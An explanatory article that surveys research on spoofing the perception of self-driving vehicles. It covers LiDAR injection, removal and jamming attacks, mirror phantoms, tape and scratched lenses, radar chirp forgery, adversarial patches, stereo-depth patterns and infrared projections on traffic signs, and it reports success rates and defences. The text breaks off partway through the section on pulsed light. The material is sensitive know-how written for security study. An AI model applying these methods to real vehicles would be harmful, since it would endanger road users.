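# Spoofing of AI perception in safety-critical systems, and why classical safety margins do not carry over

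## What is a safety margin, and what does it mean to spoof a perception system?

Spoofing a perception system means giving a sensor, or the software that interprets its data, false but plausible input so that the machine acts on it. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed laser pulses from the roadside at a self-driving test vehicle travelling at 15 km/h on a private road. A wall appeared in the vehicle's sensor data where the road was empty, and the vehicle stopped and stood still for as long as the attack lasted.

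Engineers usually deal with unexpected conditions by building in a safety margin. Cars, drones and aircraft now depend on cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). They also depend on learned perception, which is software, usually a neural network trained on examples, that turns sensor data into objects, distances and labels. Whether a safety margin can cover deception of this software depends on the assumptions engineers make when they set the margin. Most of the research concerns road vehicles, and its results apply only partly to drones and aircraft.

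### Three classical margins

A safety margin is the distance between the load or disturbance that engineers expect a system to meet and the one at which it fails. Its oldest form is the factor of safety, the failure load divided by the design load, which the French engineer Bernard Forest de Bélidor apparently introduced in 1729. A beam designed to carry 10 kilonewtons that breaks at 20 has a factor of 2, which is common for the structural members of buildings, where designers understand the loads well. Pressure vessels have factors of 3.5 to 4. Higher factors would make aircraft too heavy, so the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets a factor of 1.5 for transport aeroplanes, applied to the limit load (the greatest load designers expect in service). The current Code sets the same factor for rotorcraft.

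A feedback loop, such as a cruise control that measures speed and corrects the throttle, can fail without any part breaking. If the correction is too strong or too late, it adds to the error instead of reducing it, and the speed oscillates more and more widely. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's amplification can rise before the loop becomes unstable in this way. The phase margin is the extra lag it can tolerate, expressed as an angle of the oscillation. For example, a loop with an amplification of 2 and three successive lags of one second each, $L(s) = 2/(s+1)^3$, becomes unstable when the amplification reaches 8, so its gain margin is 4. Its phase margin is about 68 degrees, or roughly 1.5 seconds of extra delay at the relevant frequency.

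Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) testing checks that a device keeps working amid the radio emissions of other equipment. A laboratory exposes the device to a field of set strength, and the immunity level is the highest strength at which the device still performs as specified. If a control unit works in fields up to 30 volts per metre and the strongest field expected at its location is 10 volts per metre, the margin is a factor of 3, or about 9.5 decibels.

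The three calculations share some assumptions that engineers rarely need to spell out:

- The disturbance has a known physical unit, such as kilonewtons, seconds of delay or volts per metre.
- More of it is worse. A beam that holds 20 kilonewtons also holds 15, and nobody has to test 15.
- Nearby cases behave alike, which is why a laboratory can test a few samples at a few frequencies and generalise.
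- Nature does not choose the worst case on purpose.

Even metal does not fit this description completely. A load well below a part's yield strength can break it after enough repetitions, so designers have to allow for fatigue separately. But such exceptions are physical regularities, and they do not change once engineers have found them.

The assumption about nature does the most work, and it shows up in the mathematics. Structural engineers who prefer probabilities to fixed factors compute the chance of failure as

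$$P_f = \int F_R(s)\, f_S(s)\, ds,$$

where $f_S(s)$ is the probability density of a load of size $s$ and $F_R(s)$ is the probability that the structure's strength falls below $s$. The density $f_S$ describes wind, traffic or snow, none of which depends on where this particular structure is weak. Someone who studies the structure first and then picks the load has no such density, and the integral loses its meaning. The problem already reaches conventional hardware. According to *PhantomLiDAR* (2025), a conference paper on electromagnetic attacks, the internal modules of a LiDAR can pass strict EMC testing and still malfunction under interference that an attacker has designed for them.

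### From the laser pulse to the brakes

A LiDAR fires a pulse, measures the time $\Delta t$ until the echo returns, and computes the distance as $d = c\,\Delta t/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Repeating this at many angles gives a point cloud, which is a list of points, each with three coordinates and a brightness. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) traced how the point cloud is then processed in Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu.

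Apollo first discards points that lie off the road according to its map. It sorts the rest, out to 60 metres, into a flat grid of 512 by 512 cells, and describes each cell by eight numbers, such as the count of points and their greatest height. A neural network then estimates for every cell, among other things, the probability that it belongs to an obstacle. The software keeps cells above a threshold of 0.5, joins them into clusters, drops clusters whose average confidence is below 0.1, and draws a box around each remaining cluster. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next and calculates speeds. The prediction module extends the tracks into the future, the planning module determines whether to stop or change lane, and the control module operates the brakes.

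The number of false points is a poor counterpart in this chain to the load on a beam, because an attack's success depends on how the points are arranged. A real vehicle that Apollo detects can have as many as a thousand points, yet Cao and colleagues needed at most 60 to fake an obstacle. One of their fake obstacles began as 20 injected points and became an object of 283 points in the software's output, because the flat grid loses height information and Apollo included genuine reflections from the ground in the cluster. Cruder patterns from the same kind of laser equipment, including a fake wall, produced no obstacle at all. When Cao and colleagues searched for good arrangements with a standard optimisation method, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that had the intended effect, here at the level of the perception module) was 30%; a better search raised it to about 75%.

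So the disturbance has no obvious unit, and more of it is not reliably worse. The assumption that nearby cases behave alike is also doubtful, because the cases have to be close in the way the network represents them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that people cannot always intuit which inputs a model will process as meaningfully different from its training data.

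A successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm at the level of the vehicle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress this point in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), where they reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and graphed, for each, how the error would have to spread through the system. In their worked example, a fake vehicle that appears very close ahead makes the car brake hard at once, but placing a fake object within five metres of a modern LiDAR remains difficult. A moving fake at medium range can have the same effect less directly. The tracker gives it a speed, prediction extends its path until it conflicts with the car's own, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. This requires false returns that persist over many consecutive frames and survive sensor fusion, the step that combines data from several sensors into one picture.

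The later modules can therefore filter an error or enlarge it. Two specialists drew the graphs independently, using expert judgement, and then reconciled them, so the graphs indicate which routes are plausible but not how often an attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues also cover drones and ground robots, which have a similar layout of modules. However, drones rely heavily on motion sensors for stabilisation, while self-driving cars also track other road users and predict their movements.

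Results about how the vehicle moves also need care. In Apollo's simulator, Cao and colleagues' fake obstacle made the car brake from 43 km/h to zero within a second. That deceleration, about 12 metres per second squared, is more than ordinary tyres can normally achieve on a dry road. The simulator has no physics engine and moves the car exactly as the software plans, so the result is good evidence that the software decided to stop, but it doesn't reliably show how a real car would behave.

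### What attackers do, and what they know

An injection attack makes a perception system detect an object that is not there, while a removal attack makes it miss a real object. An injection attack may need only a few frames of a fake wall to cause hard braking, whereas a removal attack has to hide a pedestrian for at least several consecutive frames.

Jamming overwhelms a sensor so that it yields no useful reading, while spoofing makes it produce a false one. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that spoofing works because the attacker's signal arrives through the same physical channel as the genuine one, and the sensor accepts it as legitimate. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2024) sorts LiDAR attacks into these two classes, but the distinction is not sharp, since its account of jamming describes cheap infrared sources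 that create false dots and cannot blind the sensor.

Removal attacks further blur the line between spoofing and jamming. In a second test, Sato and colleagues flooded the LiDAR with pulses until most of the points from an SUV-sized inflatable car disappeared, and the test vehicle drove into it. They compare the method to jamming, which is fair in physical terms, but the software treated the lack of a recognisable object as an open road, so the attack also deceived the vehicle. If the software had reported a sensor fault and slowed the vehicle down, the same pulses would have counted only as jamming.

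An attacker can also change the scene without interfering with the sensor's signal. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) did this with ordinary mirrors in *Seeing is Deceiving*. A LiDAR computes distance as if light travelled straight out and straight back. When a pulse bounces off a mirror onto another surface and returns the same way, the sensor uses the full length of the path and places that surface in empty space behind the mirror. A real car travelling at 8 km/h stopped for such a phantom while running Autoware, an open-source driving system that Sato and colleagues also used. In the clearest case, the detector labelled the phantom a vehicle with 74% confidence. A mirror placed in front of a traffic cone hid it, and the software marked the cone's position as free. Every pulse in these tests came from the LiDAR itself, so a check that rejects foreign pulses would not have caught either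 attack.

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can physically do. The usual terms for the attacker's knowledge come from machine learning. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's internals and training data, and black-box if the attacker lacks these but can submit inputs and see the outputs. LiDAR researchers use the same terms for knowledge of the sensor. As Sato and colleagues use them, a white-box attacker knows the scan pattern and where the LiDAR is pointing at each moment, a grey-box attacker knows part of this, and a black-box attacker needs none of it.

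The two usages are easy to mix up. The fake wall at 15 km/h was a white-box attack on the sensor, an older type with a predictable scan. Newer sensors vary their timing, which defeats this method. The attack involved no neural network, because the detector in that vehicle just grouped points that lay close together. The mirror attack is black-box in both senses, since its attacker sees only whether the car brakes or swerves.

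Where the target is a learned model, the attacker has a further option, the adversarial example: an input altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output. The idea became prominent in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that a state-of-the-art classifier labelled correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that a person would typically see no difference, yet the classifier changed its answer. (A chosen change can be far smaller than a random one with the same effect.) In a form that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed in 2017, the attacker starts from an input $x$ and looks for the closest altered input $x'$ that makes the model $M$ return a chosen wrong label $y'$:

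$$\min \lVert x - x' \rVert_p \quad \text{such that} \quad M(x') = y' \ \text{ and } \ x' \in X.$$

The double bars are a norm, which measures the size of the change, and $X$ is the set of valid inputs. An attack is targeted if it must produce a set label $y'$, and untargeted if any error will do. Cao and colleagues also treated their attack as an optimisation problem, but they wrote a new objective for the goal of making a fake obstacle appear close in front of the car. For a car on a road, much depends on $X$, which has to describe what a laser, a mirror or a sticker can actually do to the data. Gilmer and colleagues complain that much of the work on defences concentrated on making the change small and neglected what $X$ should contain. Their complaint fits roadside attacks well, since a mirror beside a junction can be visible as long as it looks unremarkable.

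### Immunity and bounded vulnerability

A developer who claims that a vehicle is safe against spoofing could mean that it has immunity or that it has bounded vulnerability. Immunity means that no attack in a stated class succeeds. Bounded vulnerability means that attacks in the class may succeed, but the harm they cause stays within a stated limit. If $A$ is the class of attacks and $h(a)$ is the harm that attack $a$ causes, then $h(a) \le H$ for every $a$ in $A$, with $H$ fixed in advance. In EMC testing, "immunity" refers to a field strength, but here it refers to a class of attacks. A claim of immunity to laser pulses therefore does not cover attacks that use mirrors.

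Immunity and bounded vulnerability are both claims about every attack in the class, so an attack success rate cannot establish either one. A 4% success rate refutes immunity but doesn't show how much harm the successful attacks can cause. Immunity must be shown within the perception software, where the disturbance has no natural unit. Bounded vulnerability can be stated in physical quantities for the vehicle, such as impact speed or braking force, which brings it closer to the classical margin. However, a cap on braking force that limits the harm from a fake wall also increases the harm from a real one.

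Sato and colleagues relied on a bound of this kind in their removal test. They limited the vehicle to 5 km/h, a speed they judged low enough to avoid damaging the facilities, and let it hit the inflatable car.

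## How can LiDAR and radar be made to report false objects or miss real ones?

A LiDAR computes distance as $d = c\,\Delta t/2$, so a return that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes a surface appear 15 metres farther away. Light travels 30 metres in that time, and the formula halves this because the pulse travels to the surface and back.

After each pulse, a LiDAR receiver has to wait long enough for an echo from the edge of its range, which is about 670 nanoseconds for a range of 100 metres. In the basic design, the receiver counts any sufficiently strong pulse of the right wavelength that arrives in this time as an echo, because nothing in the pulse identifies the laser that sent it. The sensor then places a point in the direction it is scanning at that moment. An attacker can therefore set the point's distance by timing the pulse, but can move the point only along that line.

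### Relayed and patterned injection

The earliest LiDAR spoofing attack, from 2015, captured the sensor's own pulse and sent it back. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) explain in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* that such a relay cannot place a fake object closer than the attacker's device or in a different direction. The device itself would be a nearer obstacle than the fake object, so the attack is fairly useless against a car.

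To make a false object appear closer to the LiDAR than the attacker's device is, the attacker has to fire before the LiDAR's pulse reaches the device. Older sensors fire on a fixed schedule, so the attacker can pick up the LiDAR's scan with a light detector and calculate when the next pulses will come. The timing has to be precise, because an error of two thirds of a nanosecond shifts the false object by 10 centimetres.

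Attackers could inject about 10 false points into a LiDAR scan in 2017 and 200 by 2020. Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000, spread over more than 80 degrees, at distances of 2 to 10 metres from a Velodyne VLP-16, an older rotating LiDAR. A real car close ahead produces roughly 2,000 points over 15 degrees, so they could fake a complete car. Cao and colleagues' 2019 attack, which faked an obstacle with 60 points, relied on a weakness in Apollo's network. Injecting all the points of a car requires no such weakness, because a network that receives them should report a car.

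Single points in the drawn shapes were off by about 10 centimetres within a frame, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 centimetres from one frame to the next. Earlier researchers had assumed larger errors, and so underestimated how often detectors would report the fake shapes as real objects.

The VLP-16 was also the only one of the seven sensors in this part of the study on which a freely chosen pattern of false points worked. Even the VLP-32c, from the same manufacturer and generation, fires two lasers at once, so false points come in pairs at the same distance. The difference matters because nearly all earlier research had used the VLP-16. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated LiDAR attacks, still assumes a roadside attacker who needs only the published scan pattern and no access to the perception model. This assumption is realistic for the VLP-16 but much less so for sensors that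 vary their timing.

False points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many robots and some cars locate themselves by matching each LiDAR scan with earlier ones while they build a map, which is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) shaped and timed false points to make this matching go wrong, so that the position estimate drifted even without a false object. The attack worked in city streets and indoor spaces, where the many real features often defeat ordinary spoofing.

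### Removal through the sensor's own rules

A laser pulse can hit several surfaces, such as a window and the wall behind it, each of which returns an echo. By default, many LiDARs record only one return per direction, usually the strongest. Hau, Co and colleagues used this rule in 2021 to hide objects. A false return that appears to come from behind the target replaces the genuine one, which moves the point out of the area where a detector looks for the object. In simulation, the attack made common detectors noticeably worse even when the points to move were chosen at random.

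Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, placed the false return very close to the sensor instead. LiDARs and driving software discard points below a minimum distance, since readings there are unreliable and often come from rain or the car's own roof. The VLP-16 discards everything within 40 centimetres, and Apollo's default for this sensor is 90. The attack then takes two steps:

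1. The strong false return displaces the genuine echo.
2. The distance filter deletes the false return, and no point remains.

Both rules work as their designers intended. A vehicle developer can set the software's threshold to zero but usually cannot change the one inside the sensor. A traffic cone still vanished from the data even when the sensor recorded two returns per pulse.

The attacker needs a clear view of the LiDAR and knowledge of its firing schedule, but no knowledge of the neural network. Indoors, Cao and colleagues reliably removed all points across 45 degrees. In an outdoor test, a pedestrian walked past four metres in front of a parked vehicle, and the LiDAR data contained no points from the pedestrian while they were in the affected region. On recorded street scenes with simulated removal, Apollo's detector stopped detecting pedestrians once the attack covered 3 degrees and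 cars once it covered 15 degrees. Combining LiDAR with camera images did not prevent this. Three fusion models detected between 63% and 80% of the pedestrians without the attack, but only 4% when it covered 4 degrees.

Cao and colleagues' best-known figures come from a test in which a camera-guided mount kept the laser on a VLP-16 on the roof of a moving car. The car travelled at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone, starting 5 metres away. The attack removed at least 90% of the target's points in 92.7% of cases and all of them in 83.6%. This test measured only the loss of raw points, at walking pace and with a person controlling the car. To study the effect on driving, they used a simulator and assumed that every point in the attacked region disappeared. Apollo then accelerated to 32 km/h and hit pedestrians and stopped cars, even when the attack covered only 5 degrees. It could hit an obstacle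 even after the obstacle reappeared, because a car with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop.

### Removal by high-frequency pulses

An attacker can also give up on prediction altogether. An attack from 2017 simply shone a strong continuous laser at the sensor, but it hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres across, for less than four seconds. Sato and colleagues replaced the continuous beam with pulses that come faster than the LiDAR's own. Whenever the LiDAR fires, a false pulse then arrives shortly afterwards. If the attacker's pulses are a time $T$ apart, the false distance is random:

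$$d_{\text{false}} \sim U\!\left(0,\ \frac{cT}{2}\right),$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution, in which every distance in the range is equally likely. The points of a car scatter along their lines of sight, and its shape dissolves into noise. In a physical test, five real vehicles in front of a LiDAR disappeared from the output of Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. The attacker has to aim at the sensor but needs to know nothing about its scan.

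*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result of jamming as nearly pure noise from which software cannot recover the scene, because the false points are statistically similar to genuine ones. Sato and colleagues suggest that software could still recognise the noise's salt-and-pepper pattern. These claims are compatible, since a vehicle might detect that one region is jammed without being able to determine what is there.

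### What newer LiDARs stopped

Newer LiDARs randomly vary the timing of their pulses, mainly to keep sensors on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which gives the pulses a signature that a genuine echo must match. Sato and colleagues tested how these features affect attacks, using three older LiDARs and six newer ones. They also tested five detectors of three main types, which process the point cloud as a grid of small boxes, as individual points or as a mixture of the two.

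Both features stopped the attacks that depend on prediction, so precise injection and removal below the minimum distance no longer worked on the newer sensors. An attacker can still inject points, but timing randomisation shifts each one by an unpredictable distance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres on the RoboSense Helios and 110 metres on the Leddar Pixell.

How much this helps depends heavily on the detector. Sato and colleagues inserted a fake car into recorded street data, added the measured shifts and counted how often a detector reported it. The following success rates are for one network design, PointPillars, trained on five different datasets:

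| Training data | No randomisation | Average over five randomised sensors |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

So the same defence in the same network design can be almost fully effective or ineffective, depending on the training data. The Lyft and nuScenes versions can recognise a vehicle from as few as 10 points, which makes them easy to fool with scattered fake points but hard to stop from detecting real vehicles. The opposite is true of the Waymo and Apollo versions. A developer who tunes a detector against one kind of attack may therefore make it more vulnerable to the other.

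Sato and colleagues recommend making the randomisation as strong as possible, but their results support this only partly, because more randomness did not reliably give more protection. Against the KITTI version, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases with the Helios's small shifts and in 60% with the Pixell's very large ones. This may be because they counted any detected object that overlapped the fake car's position as a success, and widely scattered points may form such objects by chance.

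High-frequency removal still worked when the LiDAR randomised its firing times, because the attacker doesn't need to know when it will fire. A Livox Horizon lost about 19,000 points. The attack hid objects from detectors less often on the Helios than on the VLP-16 (by 35% on average), but this made little difference to the simulated vehicle. The vehicle, running Apollo at 40 km/h, hit a stationary car in all ten trials when the attack began 17 metres away or more, and in none when it began at 10 metres.

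Fingerprinting had nearly the reverse effect. The Hesai XT32 sends pulses in pairs and apparently checks the interval between them, so random pulses passed only when they happened to match. This gave about 100 false points, usually too few to hide a car. The attack still fooled the Apollo-trained detector in 32% of cases, but the simulated vehicle never crashed, probably because its tracker kept following the car when the detector missed it. Fingerprinting did little against injection, because 100 points were usually enough to make a detector report a car. The success rate fell by only 3% on average, though that figure assumes that the points that pass are a random sample of an accurately spoofed car, which favors the attacker.

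A more complex fingerprint would make spoofing harder, but eye-safety rules cap the laser power. If a LiDAR sends $N$ pulses per measurement, each can have only $1/N$ of the power, and the range shrinks to roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its single-pulse value. Four pulses would roughly halve the detection range.

These findings don't cover every LiDAR on the market. The Ouster OS1-32 looked almost immune, with only 28 affected points, but the attack laser didn't match its unusual wavelength. Sato and colleagues also had no access to LiDARs that operate at 1,550 nanometres or to those that Waymo builds for its robotaxis, and the sensors they tested were stationary. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that a laser attacker must aim precisely and keep interacting with the sensor, which is hard when the target moves. Sato and colleagues did, however, later study attacks on vehicles at high speed and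 long distance.

### Interference, mirrors and tape

A LiDAR's receiver converts faint light into a small voltage and amplifies it. A radio-frequency field can induce a voltage in the same circuits without passing through the lens, so an optical filter does not block it. *GhostImage* (2020) refers to experiments in which such interference made light sensors report brighter or darker conditions than the real ones. In *PhantomLiDAR*, the same kind of attack made LiDAR modules malfunction despite strict EMC testing. The attacker has to get a strong enough field to the sensor's electronics but does not have to hit its window with a beam.

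Mirrors need no emitter at all. The phantom that a mirror creates appears at a distance of

$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{\text{LiDAR–mirror}} + d_{\text{mirror–surface}}.$$

If a mirror is 5 metres from the sensor and reflects a wall 6 metres from the mirror, the sensor reports a surface 11 metres away in the direction of the mirror. Randomising or fingerprinting the pulses does not help, because the returning pulse is the sensor's own.

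Yahia and colleagues tested the attack on a Kia Soul with an Ouster OS1-128 LiDAR and needed access only to the roadside. They measured the phantom's effects from the raw points to the car's behaviour. With a small mirror, the detector labelled the phantom "unknown", which the planner still treated as an obstacle. With twice the mirror area, the detector reported a car with 65% confidence. The mirror's angle determined when the phantom appeared. In some runs, the car stopped well before the turn. In others, the phantom appeared at very close range when the turn was almost complete, and the car braked abruptly.

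The evidence for the removal attack is weaker. The mirror hid the traffic cone at all four angles tested, but Yahia and colleagues did not test the attack with the car driving itself towards the cone. The mirror also has to stand between the car and the object, so a car relying on its LiDAR would hit the mirror first.

Like laser injection, the mirror attack has no simple measure of strength. As a car approaches, the number of false points first rises and then falls. In simulation, clusters of about 200, 55 and 25 points all caused an emergency stop. The smallest cluster came from the largest mirror, which was also the farthest away and at the steepest angle. Each stop led to a rear-end collision because the car braked from over 25 km/h to zero in about a second and the car behind reacted too late. The collisions depend as much on the second car's simple driving rules as on the mirror.

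In August 2026, Marco Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at a vehicle-security symposium run by USENIX, a computing association. Their attacker places a specific tape over a car's LiDAR or camera, and the tape stays there as the car drives. The title suggests that the tape shifts the sensor's view, which would be harder to notice than a blocked view. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, notes that the attack requires physical contact but that both sensors can be reached from outside the car, and he doubts that many owners check them for tape.

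*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a close parallel for cameras, in which the attacker makes a small scratch on the front of the lens while the car is unattended. Having to touch the car is a real obstacle, but the attacker only has to do it once. Afterwards, the attacker doesn't need to be present or aim a laser, and the alteration affects only that car, wherever it goes. The natural countermeasure is to inspect the sensor's window, since searching the roadside would find nothing.

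### Radar

Most car radars transmit a chirp, a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and it calculates the delay from the difference between the two frequencies. If the frequency rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from a car 50 metres away, which takes a third of a microsecond to return, is 10 megahertz below the current transmission.

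To measure speed, the radar compares successive chirps. A car that approaches at 10 metres per second moves half a millimetre in 50 microseconds, which shortens the round trip by one millimetre. With a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, typical for these radars, that is a quarter of a wave, and the radar can see the echo's phase shift by this amount. The two measurements are

$$d = \frac{c\,f_b}{2S}, \qquad v = \frac{\lambda\,\Delta\varphi}{4\pi T_c},$$

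where $f_b$ is the frequency difference, $S$ is the rate at which the chirp rises, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, and $\Delta\varphi$ is the change of phase between chirps that start a time $T_c$ apart.

A false echo can forge both the distance and the speed that a radar measures. If the attacker sends back a copy of the radar's chirp with a chosen delay, the radar computes a false distance. If the copy's phase also advances a little with every chirp, the radar computes a false speed. A stationary roadside transmitter can therefore imitate an approaching car. As with LiDAR, a copy sent after the original arrives can't appear closer than the transmitter. To fake a nearer object, the attacker must predict the next chirp, which is harder if the radar varies its chirps.

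Signal strength favours the attacker because a false signal travels only one way. A radar signal spreads out on its way to an object and again on its way back, so a genuine echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while the attacker's signal weakens with the square. Doubling the distance weakens the echo by a factor of 16 and the false signal by only 4. However, the forged distance and speed have to agree over time. An object approaching at 10 metres per second must be one metre closer after a tenth of a second, and a tracker can detect a fake whose distance doesn't change to match its speed.

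According to *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023), Yan and colleagues jammed and spoofed the radar of a production car, a Tesla Model S, several years ago without physical access to the vehicle. They did the same to its ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances by sound.

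## How can cameras and image classifiers be deceived?

A camera records only the light that reaches it, so software must infer from the image what the objects are, how far away they are and what they mean. An attacker can change the scene, for example by putting a printed pattern on an object, or exploit the way the camera's hardware and built-in processing turn light into an image. If a language model interprets the image, the attacker can also put a written instruction in the camera's view.

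### Printed patterns and changing views

An image classifier scores every possible label and returns the one with the highest score. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker designs to change these scores. The patch can be plainly visible, but it covers only part of the picture, and the attacker does not control the rest.

Suppose a classifier gives a stop sign a score of 0.7 for "stop" and 0.2 for "speed limit 50", and the attacker wants the second label. A loss function measures how far away that goal is:

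$$L(x) = \max_{i \neq t} f_i(x) - f_t(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the score of label $i$ for the image $x$, and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The loss here is 0.5, and the attack succeeds once it drops below zero. A computer can change the pattern step by step and keep the changes that lower the loss.

A pattern that works on one photograph often fails on the road. The sign grows and turns in the picture as the car approaches, the light changes, and the printer and the camera both distort the colours. Attackers therefore use a method called expectation over transformation, which looks for the pattern with the lowest average loss over many simulated views:

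$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \Omega}\big[\,L\big(\omega(A(x,P))\big)\big].$$

Here $A(x,P)$ is the image with the pattern $P$ added, $\Omega$ is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and $\omega$ is one random condition from that range, such as a slightly dark view from 20 degrees to the left. At each step, the computer renders the pattern under several random conditions and averages the losses. A pattern that works from only one angle has a poor average loss, so the search moves away from it.

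The attacker has to choose $\Omega$. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic signs at viewing angles of up to 35 degrees, with tilts of up to 6 degrees and brightness changes of up to 20%. They also added motion blur and shrank the signs to as little as 18 pixels across. They left out unrealistic conditions because a wider range makes it harder to find any pattern that works.

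A pattern with a low average loss can still fail in some views, which is a bigger problem for removal attacks than for injection attacks.

### Stereo cameras and repeated patterns

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from the difference between their images. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. The distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

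where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the lenses and $d$ is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 30 centimetres apart, a shift of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

To find the shift, the software compares a spot in the left image with possible matches in the right one and picks the match with the lowest cost $C(x,d)$. Regular stripes make several matches look equally good. As *DepthVanish* (2025) puts it in a formula,

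$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,\,d+ns)$$

for every whole number $n$, where $s$ is the width in pixels after which the pattern repeats. If the stripes in the example repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels fit equally well, and the object could be 15, 10 or 7.5 metres away.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) describes a test on a real vehicle in which Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of that car closer than it was, which was enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in neural networks. Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker. The announcement gives no success rates,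 and the team will present the full study in November.

Rampazzi's team also found that a small pattern can be enough if the attacker places it well. But simple repetition does not always work. In *DepthVanish*, when a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away, the network still estimated the distance at 7.1 metres. The edges of the patch and the surface around it may have allowed the network to find the correct match. The attack therefore optimises the intervals within the pattern.

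*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes an attack that covers a whole object with a camouflage texture. The attacker renders the texture as it would appear through both lenses of a stereo camera from various viewpoints, and optimises it until the object blends into the background in the depth estimate. In complete driving software, such textures led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

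A second lens is also a weak check on the first. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera shifted the estimated depth even though the other lens was clean. The camera computes a single depth estimate from the difference between the two lenses' images, so an error in either image affects the estimate, and software has no second estimate to compare it with.

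### Infrared light on traffic signs

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. A filter could block it, but many car makers leave the filter out because it weakens the camera's vision in the dark and makes lane markings harder to detect. Zimmer and colleagues used near-infrared light to project a pattern of small squares onto traffic signs, so the camera recorded the pattern while the signs looked normal to people.

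In one black-box attack, the attacker can see the classifier's scores. The attacker starts with randomly placed squares, replaces some of them and keeps the new arrangement if the loss falls. In simulation with German signs in near darkness, making the classifier read a speed limit sign as the highest limit took 28 attempts on average and succeeded for 99.9% of the images. Making it read a stop sign as a speed limit took 376 attempts on average and succeeded for 76%, probably because the two kinds of sign look less alike.

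The physical tests gave the following success rates:

| Attacker's goal | Still camera, indoors | Still camera, outdoors | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign read as another sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
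| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The columns measure different things. With a still camera, Zimmer and colleagues tried ten patterns per goal, so 90% means nine worked. The camera was 4 metres from the sign in most of these tests, and 7 metres away when the goal was to hide the sign. For the moving car, they counted video frames as the car drove past, starting 30 metres away. The 100% figure therefore applies only to the still camera. No driving software acted on the labels, so the tests do not show how a car would have behaved.

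Success also depended on the camera's position. Indoors, success rates were over 90% at most of the positions tested, but the rate for one goal dropped to 50% when the camera was 5 metres in front of the sign and 2.5 metres to the side.

Daylight is a bigger limit because it drowns out the infrared pattern. In simulation, the attack on stop signs succeeded for 69% of the German images at 2,000 lux but only about 1% at 5,000 lux. Open daylight often exceeds 10,000 lux, and the physical tests took place at about 1,000. The attack is therefore more realistic at dusk, at night or in deep shade. Headlights do not prevent it, because European rules limit how much light they cast at sign height.

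Zimmer and colleagues used research classifiers trained on public datasets, so commercial sign recognition may react differently. However, an attacker may not need access to the exact model. In simulation, patterns optimised for a small network also fooled three larger ones in 58% to 75% of cases.

Common defences, such as smoothing the image or adding attacked images to the training data, reduced the attack's success rate but left it above 60% in simulation. Certified defences against patches cover parts of the image and check whether the label changes, but covering a digit on a speed sign also makes the correct label ambiguous. Zimmer and colleagues then built a detector for this particular attack. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, reached 99%.

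### Pulsed light

Many cameras cannot capture a bright sky and a dark road in a single exposure, so they take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). The short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and the long ones in dark areas. This works only if the light stays roughly the same during the sequence.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, violated this condition with a pulsed lamp. The light that the lamp adds to exposure $b$ is proportional to

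$$Q_b = E \int_{W_b} p(t)\,dt,$$

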